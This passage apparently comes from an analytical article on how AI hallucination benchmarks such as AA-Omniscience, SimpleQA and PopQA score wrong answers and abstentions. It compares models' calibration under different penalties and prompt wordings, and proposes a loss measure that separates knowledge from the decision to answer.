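AA-Omniscience, which the Jais team also used, covers many more models than these experiments. The testing company Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025. Its 6,000 questions cover fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, but not by how much, so the rubric is only partly open.

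The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. This is a penalty of 1, multiplied by 100. Partly correct answers and abstentions count as zero. The test also reports the hallucination rate:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{abstained}}$$

Among the models with published sizes, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less. Size alone did not predict index scores. For example, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 outscored models of similar and larger size. This fits the view that small models need not be worse at declining to answer when unsure, but it does not show that they are better.

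The next table gives penalised scores for four of the models, calculated from the published figures. The rate for Claude 4.1 Opus is calculated from its accuracy and its index of 4.8.

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −0.06 | −0.50 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 0.05 | −0.58 |
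| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 0.00 | −0.78 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −0.10 | −1.09 |

Haiku belongs to Anthropic's smallest line of models and Opus was its largest, though Anthropic does not disclose their sizes. Opus scores higher at a penalty of 1 because it answers more questions correctly, but Haiku overtakes it once the penalty passes about 2. The Claude 3 versions show the same pattern on SimpleQA. The results in the earlier table give Haiku −0.15 and Opus −0.13 at a penalty of 1, and −0.54 and −0.87 at a penalty of 3. A higher penalty can therefore favour the model with fewer correct answers. These penalties are hypothetical, since neither model had been told of them.

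Even so, Haiku is far from ideal. It scores below zero at both penalties, when it could have scored zero by never answering. A model that never answered would have ranked fourth among the 36 models at launch, because only three had a positive index. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that a future version of the index could reduce the penalty to 0.5, which would lower the threshold for answering to 33%. Even the most cautious model, however, attempted 42% of the questions.

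The Jais 3 family allows a comparison between models of different sizes that share one training recipe. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the published results give scores of −0.09 for the 0.9-billion-parameter model, −0.01 for the 7-billion model and 0.07 for the 375-billion model. The smallest and largest models have similar hallucination rates, 15% and 17%, so the gain in score comes almost entirely from more right answers.

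A model can also raise its index by getting more questions right, even if it rarely abstains on the rest. The website Live in the Future reported that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered a record 57% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. Those figures imply an index of roughly 20, far above the best score when the index launched. At a penalty of 3, they imply a score of about −0.6.

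The test's designers generated the questions with GPT-5 and kept those that were hard for leading models, so a small model should know almost none of the answers. This resembles the Māori example, except that the questions are in English and on familiar subjects. Always abstaining on this test would be an excellent rule for a small model, but nothing in the wording of a single question about contract law, for example, shows that the rule applies.

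### Two models with similar knowledge

OpenAI's comparison of two models on SimpleQA shows how much the decision to answer can affect scores when knowledge is about the same. gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini got similar shares of the questions right, but o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −0.04 per question and o4-mini scores −0.51. With a penalty of 3 points, the scores are −0.56 and −2.01.

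Kalai and colleagues later ran the two models again, with and without an instruction that errors carried no penalty.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Errors are free | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Errors are free | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining when a sentence in the prompt removed the penalty for wrong answers, and its accuracy then slightly exceeded o4-mini's. So it had not been abstaining for lack of knowledge.

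The model, which is sold as "mini" but whose size is undisclosed, was also more likely to abstain on questions it would have got wrong. The instruction led it to answer an extra 61.7% of the questions, but the share it got right rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed the same, about 9% of the answers it had been withholding were right, compared with 43% of the answers it had been giving.

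One possible explanation is reasoning before answering. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* noted in 2024 that o1-mini and o1-preview declined questions more often than GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, and suggested that reasoning might help them recognise which questions they can't answer. But o4-mini, also a reasoning model, hardly ever abstained. So even if reasoning helps a model judge its answers, it does not by itself make the model decline when it is unsure.

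### When the prompt causes the abstention

An abstention isn't always a sign of self-knowledge, since a model may abstain because of how the question is asked. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, tested this with logic questions. Each question gave premises and a conclusion, and the model had to decide whether the conclusion was true or false. In a revised version of the study, they tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 1,000 questions, all of which had a definite answer.

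When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average. The word's meaning hardly mattered, since replacing it with "Cerulean" or "Triangular" had a similar effect. One model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary multiple-choice questions had little effect.

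The researchers then removed the "Unknown" option from the questions on which the models had chosen it. The models got about 66% of these questions right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Ling and colleagues conclude that the abstentions reflect a bias rather than an inability to answer.

Under the threshold rule, that conclusion depends on the penalty. With a 66% chance of being right, answering earns an average of 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points at a penalty of 1, so abstaining is a mistake. At a penalty of 3, answering loses an average of 0.36 points, so "Unknown" is the better choice. The 66% also includes lucky guesses. A model could reach it by reliably answering only about a third of the questions and guessing the rest at random. The prompts stated no penalty, so the models had no confidence threshold to apply. However, a meaningless word worked nearly as well as "Unknown",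 which does look like bias.

Among Gemma 4 assistants, smaller models chose "Unknown" more often than larger ones, while among base models the larger ones chose it more often. The smallest Gemma 4 assistants were also the most cautious in the SimpleQA Verified results reported with Jais 3. Some of that caution may be a habit from post-training rather than a recognition of missing facts, although the logic questions required no stored facts.

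On factual questions, the wording of the prompt can greatly change a small model's behaviour. Zong and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on the same PopQA questions with several prompts. The last row shows their full method, which combines a request for a confidence figure, a reward for abstaining and five general principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence".

| Prompt | Answered | Right when it answered | Score at penalty 1 |
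|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 96% | 32% | −0.35 |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 0.2% | 88% | 0.00 |
| Payoffs of +1 and −1, with a request for confidence | 93% | 31% | −0.36 |
| Full method | 45% | 49% | −0.01 |

When simply allowed to abstain, the model answered only about 30 of the 14,267 questions. Its score rose to zero, as the easier side predicts, but it withheld almost all of the answers it would have got right, as the harder side predicts. The full method also brought the score almost to zero, but the model still gave about 80% of the answers it would have got right and withheld 69% of those it would have got wrong. By the researchers' measure of how well abstentions target errors, it did better than Gemini with the same prompt.

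A single prompt therefore can't establish how well calibrated a small model is. Llama 3 8B could support either side, depending on how the prompt is worded.

### Separating the decision from the knowledge

None of the usual scores separately measures how well a model decides whether to answer or abstain. A model that refuses every question has a hallucination rate of 0%. A score that penalises wrong answers does not reward refusal in that way, but it rises with knowledge, so a large model can outscore a small one while making worse decisions about when to answer.

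A better measure for this question is the score a model loses compared with a perfect abstainer that has the same knowledge. The perfect abstainer gives every answer the model would get right and withholds every answer it would get wrong. If the model would get a share *k* of the questions right when forced to answer all of them, the perfect abstainer scores *k* at any penalty. The loss is then

$$\text{loss}=k-\text{score}=m+Lw$$

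where *m* is the share of questions on which the model withheld a right answer and *w* is the share on which it gave a wrong one. The two kinds of mistake appear separately, and the penalty sets how much the second kind counts.

At a penalty of 1, models S and L both score 0.10 below the best they could have scored. S withholds ten right answers out of 100, while L withholds five and gives five wrong ones. At a penalty of 3, S still loses 0.10 and L loses 0.20. L has the higher score at both penalties, but a small model can have the easier task in the sense that S loses less of its possible score when the penalty is high.

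The two mini models also differ on this measure, despite having almost equal knowledge. With a penalty of 1 and no instruction about scoring, GPT-5-mini lost 0.27 and o4-mini lost about 0.77.

However, a low loss doesn't prove that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because S gets there by abstaining on everything. The loss should be compared with the points lost under the better of two blanket policies, answering everything or abstaining on everything, as given in the earlier table on partial knowledge. At any penalty *L*, that figure is the smaller of *k* and *L*(1 − *k*). S loses exactly as much as its best blanket policy does, so its confidence doesn't reduce its loss. L's best blanket policy would lose 0.50 at a penalty of 1, and L avoids four fifths of that loss.

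Zong and colleagues collected forced best guesses, from which both figures can be estimated for real models. These estimates are for the prompt that announced +1 and −1, at a penalty of 1.

| Test | Model | Would get right (*k*) | Loss | Loss under best blanket policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Qwen3 4B | 20% | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| PopQA | Llama 3 8B | 29% | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| PopQA | GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0.37 | 0.38 |
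| PopQA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Qwen3 4B | 6% | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Llama 3 8B | 6% | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| SimpleQA Verified | GPT-4o mini | 8% | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28% | 0.65 | 0.28 |

The last column supports OpenAI's argument about what is possible. On SimpleQA Verified, the two small models could have kept their loss to 0.06 by following a single easy rule, while Gemini would have lost 0.28 under the same rule and would need discrimination to do better. The fourth column shows that the small models did not follow this rule under this prompt. On SimpleQA Verified, the commercial models didn't follow it either, and Qwen, the smallest model whose size is known, narrowly had the lowest loss of the four.

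On TriviaQA, which asks about better-known facts, Qwen would get about 48% of the questions right if it answered them all, almost exactly the threshold. It lost 0.46, nearly as much as it would have lost by always abstaining. Gemini would get 91% right and lost 0.09. This matches the earlier prediction that deciding whether to answer is hardest for a model whose accuracy is near the threshold. On easier questions, a small model is more likely than a large one to be near it.

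The measure is imperfect because a forced guess may be less careful than a voluntary answer, and the estimate of *k* shifts slightly with the prompt. It also counts lucky guesses as knowledge, although no model could predict which guesses would be right. On true-or-false questions, this would make the perfect abstainer impossible to match, so the measure suits short factual questions with many possible answers. A test of the effect of model size would apply the measure to several models from one family, with stated penalties from 0 to 9. It would repeat each penalty with more than one wording, because a change of wording alone moved Llama 3 8B from answering nearly everything to answering almost nothing.
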